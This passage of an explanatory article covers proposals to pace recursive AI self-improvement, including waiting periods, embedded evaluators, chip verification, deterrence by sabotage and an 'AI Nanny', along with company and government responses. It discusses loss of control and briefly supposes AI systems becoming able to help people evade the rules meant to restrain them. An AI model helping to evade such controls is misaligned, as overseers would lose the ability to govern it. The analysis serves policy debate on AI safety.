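- **A waiting period.** A company waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. A regulator can extend the wait.
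- **Standards that rise with capability.** The authorities can stop training or deployment if a model's safeguards do not match its abilities.

The fourth principle is the only one that directly limits the loop's speed. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait it imposes gives people time to study a new model before that model helps build its successor.

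### How much time slowing down buys

Suppose AI would become too capable to control after three more years of progress at the historical pace. At twice that pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, developers would reach that point in 18 months. If they all returned to the historical pace, they would delay it by 18 months, which is within the range Amodei hopes for. If that point is only one year away at the historical pace, the same policy would delay it by six months.

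A company that slows down alone gains much less, because it can slow down only until its rivals catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The table is based on three assumptions: the second US company is three months behind the leader, Chinese developers are nine months behind, and everyone who does not slow down advances at the doubled pace.

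| Who returns to the historical pace | First developer reaches the threshold | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | after 18 months | none |
| The leading company | after 21 months | 3 months |
| All US companies | after 27 months | 9 months |
| US and Chinese companies | after 36 months | 18 months |

In the second row, the leader needs 36 months, but its closest rival arrives after 21. The leader has given up its lead and gained the world three months. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since rivals often learn from the leader's products. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the whole field, so a slower leader might slow its followers too.

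He also hopes they will copy Anthropic's safety practices. When researchers choose Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says makes those companies more interested in it. This could spread outside evaluation or better testing, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up a lead it has just gained. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence and so encourages its rivals to do the same.

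### What the companies did

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, or about half of a three-month lead. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if security had not improved enough by January. Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and over 100 more are following. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws and now trains its most sensitive models on isolated computers.

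Smaller research projects continue during the delay, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. It had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

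The company is also testing its own waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, no one there may use that model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. This wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, citing Reuters.

The effect of a wait depends on how fast the loop already runs. The next table shows how many generations fit into a year if work on each new generation stops completely during the wait.

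| Time to build a generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 days | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait barely affects a company that needs four months per generation. A 90-day wait would keep even a very fast loop below four generations a year, so it is most useful as a precaution against an explosion that has not started. The effect would be weaker than the table shows, because people and older models could keep working on the next generation during the wait. The wait would also apply only after a large gain in capability, so a developer could try to avoid it by splitting one large gain into several small ones.

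OpenAI's response has been less specific. After the attack on Hugging Face, Altman said in a podcast that the company had at least partly halted work in order to fix its alignment problems, according to thezvi. In September he agreed that developers need to pace frontier development and promised to accept embedded evaluators. A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. These limits would cap capability rather than the speed of progress, and they would require a measure of general intelligence that nobody has yet.

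Others have changed less. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding models would reduce misuse but would not stop the loop, just as withholding Claude Mythos Preview did not.

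Outsiders have a hard time knowing how much these measures have slowed anyone down, because they seldom see a company's plans or unreleased models. According to ETV Bharat, METR said that Anthropic's public risk report of August understated the acceleration under way. This is a good argument for embedded evaluators. Without them, a company could announce a delay that its engineers had expected anyway.

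### How governments answered

President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports this in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, along with the reaction of the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve a US monopoly and shut China out of AI governance. The companies asking for limits therefore lacked the support of the two governments they most needed.

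Both governments have since taken smaller steps. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading companies, advocates measures similar to embedded evaluators. The US has also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Amodei's waiting period was still only a proposal in early December, and Democrats will have to decide whether to pursue it when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

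Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for damage they cause through carelessness even if they follow the rules. Some critics fear the regulator more than they fear the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects rules for the richest developers to help them keep out competitors.

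The first worry is reasonable, because a government could use the power to stop training for political ends. The clear legal procedures Amodei asks for would reduce that danger, as would appeals to independent courts. The second worry is weaker against this proposal, because the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small company wouldn't face them until it had nearly caught up.

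### Three ways to enforce a limit

Agreements need some response to cheating. The main technical and military proposals make very different assumptions.

| Method | Trust | Detection | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification of chips and data centres | governments trust the inspectors and their equipment, not one another | large computing projects are hard to hide | an agency or group of states can punish violations |
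| Deterrence by sabotage | governments believe one another's threats | spies recognise a dangerous project in time | several states can each disable the others' projects |
| AI Nanny | everyone trusts one AI system and its builders | the system can watch the whole world | one system can overrule every government |

Verifying an agreement begins with tracking the hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments monitor shipments of advanced chips, keep inventories, add features that report each chip's location, and require proof when owners say they have scrapped old chips. The main purpose is to keep computing power away from terrorists and small hostile states, but the same records could support an agreement between large powers.

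A hidden reserve of chips would not help much with the largest training runs. If a country declared a million chips and hid 20,000 of the same kind, the hidden chips would need 50 months to do what the declared ones could do in one month. The hidden chips could still run many small experiments, which might be enough to improve software. A cap on chips is therefore better at limiting the size of models than at stopping research on them.

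Knowing a chip's location also does not show what it is being used for. The same data centre can serve customers in the morning and run automated AI researchers in the afternoon. Inspectors enforcing a limit on the use of AI in AI research would need to see the work itself, and a government might refuse them access because they would also see its secrets. Embedded evaluators are easier to accept within one country than between countries.

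Hendrycks and colleagues propose using deterrence to slow the race between states, because they do not expect voluntary pauses to end it. If one state comes close to superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it keeps control of the system or loses it. They would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run and ending with strikes on data centres. A state that expects this should not try for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction with nuclear weapons.

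They think this situation largely exists already because large AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. To keep it stable, they want states to announce in advance how they would respond to different actions, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them. The plan's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on goodwill or a central authority.

Enforcement needs good intelligence about rivals. Suppose one of a hundred large AI projects is dangerous and spies classify each project correctly 95 per cent of the time. They would raise about six alarms on average, about five of them false. Acting on a false alarm could start a war, but waiting for certainty could take too long. If a loop produced a new generation of AI every three months, spies who needed six months to confirm it would be two generations behind.

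The nuclear comparison is also weaker than it seems, because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a loop can close gradually as people continue to approve the results. Each step might seem too small to justify a military strike. Sabotage would delay a project without removing the knowledge behind it, since developers could restore their software from a copy and start again elsewhere. Deterrence is more credible against one huge, visible bid for dominance than against several companies that each speed up a little.

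In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested that humanity might build an "AI Nanny", a limited global AI that would delay the technological singularity until people understood it better. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to worldwide surveillance and prevent others from developing dangerous technology. Its builders would give it a strong inhibition against rapidly increasing its own intelligence.

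Such a system could detect violations that human inspectors would miss, and once in charge it would not need rival governments to agree. But building it safely would require solving much of the alignment problem first. A modest, fixed task may be easier to specify than everything people value, but this task includes deciding which research the whole world may do. A mistake would affect everyone, and the system's power to stop rivals would make the system hard to correct. Whoever built it first could also choose its rules. This method therefore requires more trust than the other two, before people have good reason to trust such a system.

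### Ordinary and protective uses

Dean Ball fears that worry about runaway recursion will turn into hostility towards any use of AI to improve AI. In Hyperdimensional, he compares this to the climate movement, parts of which he thinks went from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. The abilities that make AI dangerous in chemistry or biology could also produce new materials and medicines. Developers use AI to monitor other AI systems and study alignment, so a broad ban could make safety work much harder, perhaps impossible.

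Delay can also harm people. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If slowing AI for 18 months delayed such cures by the same amount, many people would die who might have lived. The case for pacing depends on the risk being large enough and developers using the time to reduce it.

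The best reply to Ball is to propose a narrower limit. A waiting period like Anthropic's would only keep the newest model out of capability research for a while. Doctors could still use existing models, and security teams could still test new ones. But capability research is hard to separate from safety research because, as Ball points out, work on alignment can also improve capability. Companies would have a reason to label as much as possible as safety work, and inspectors would have to judge individual projects.

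Ball supports some limits. He signed the July letter and said it would be negligent not to have a plan for slowing down. He also supports laws that keep people in actual control of AI development. He disagrees with Amodei mainly about whether a speed limit is justified before AI can develop its successor without people.

### Whether a delay changes the outcome

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion that if an intelligence explosion begins once AI passes some threshold, halving the pace of progress would only delay it, perhaps from 2028 to 2030 or from 2032 to 2037. In his view, only a complete halt would prevent the explosion, and he does not believe anyone could arrange one. He also expects alignment research to fall behind as soon as an explosion begins.

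He is right that a delay on its own prevents nothing. But two to five years would be a long time in a field that changes this fast, and could determine whether good tests or an international agreement exist when AI reaches the threshold. His argument also assumes that pacing ends at the threshold, whereas a compulsory interval between generations would still apply afterwards. In the earlier example of computing speed, a three-month minimum limited growth to sixteenfold a year, which is alarming but slower than the nearly instantaneous jump that Smith describes. However, the rule would have to remain effective as the systems it restrains became good enough to help people evade it.

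Smith also thinks the argument about explosions may be a distraction, because even ordinary rapid progress would make AI superhuman in most fields within a fairly few years. This weakens the case for any policy that waits for proof of an explosion, but not for safety standards based on what a model can do, since those apply however the model gained its abilities.

According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord thinks the loop probably will not cause an intelligence explosion, but he still supports a moratorium on superintelligence and a verifiable agreement between the US and China. He wants preparations that would be useful whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040.

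### Rival states

The oldest objection, which Vinge had already made, is that a country that slows down gives an advantage to one that does not. Amodei therefore combines pacing with measures against China. He wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment, prevent the theft of models and stop competitors from copying them by training on their answers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. If these measures lengthened the US lead in the earlier example from nine months to 15, a slowdown by all US companies would gain six more months.

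The same measures make an agreement less likely. The Chinese government can easily see a US proposal to slow down while keeping China short of chips as an attempt to make the US lead permanent, and Global Times interpreted it that way. A country can use its lead to gain time only once, whereas an agreement could continue for as long as both sides kept to it. In the earlier example, China's participation increased the time gained from 9 months to 18.

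Supporters of an agreement reply that losing control of AI would harm both the US and China, so each has a reason to slow down if the other does. One suggestion in thezvi's post on the July letter is to begin with only these two countries and expect others to follow. But a shared interest is not enough if either side thinks it can cheat without being caught, so the two governments would need a working verification system before they accepted strict limits. The people who could build one are only starting to work on it. The hotline lets the governments tell each other about an accident, but neither can yet inspect the other's data centres.
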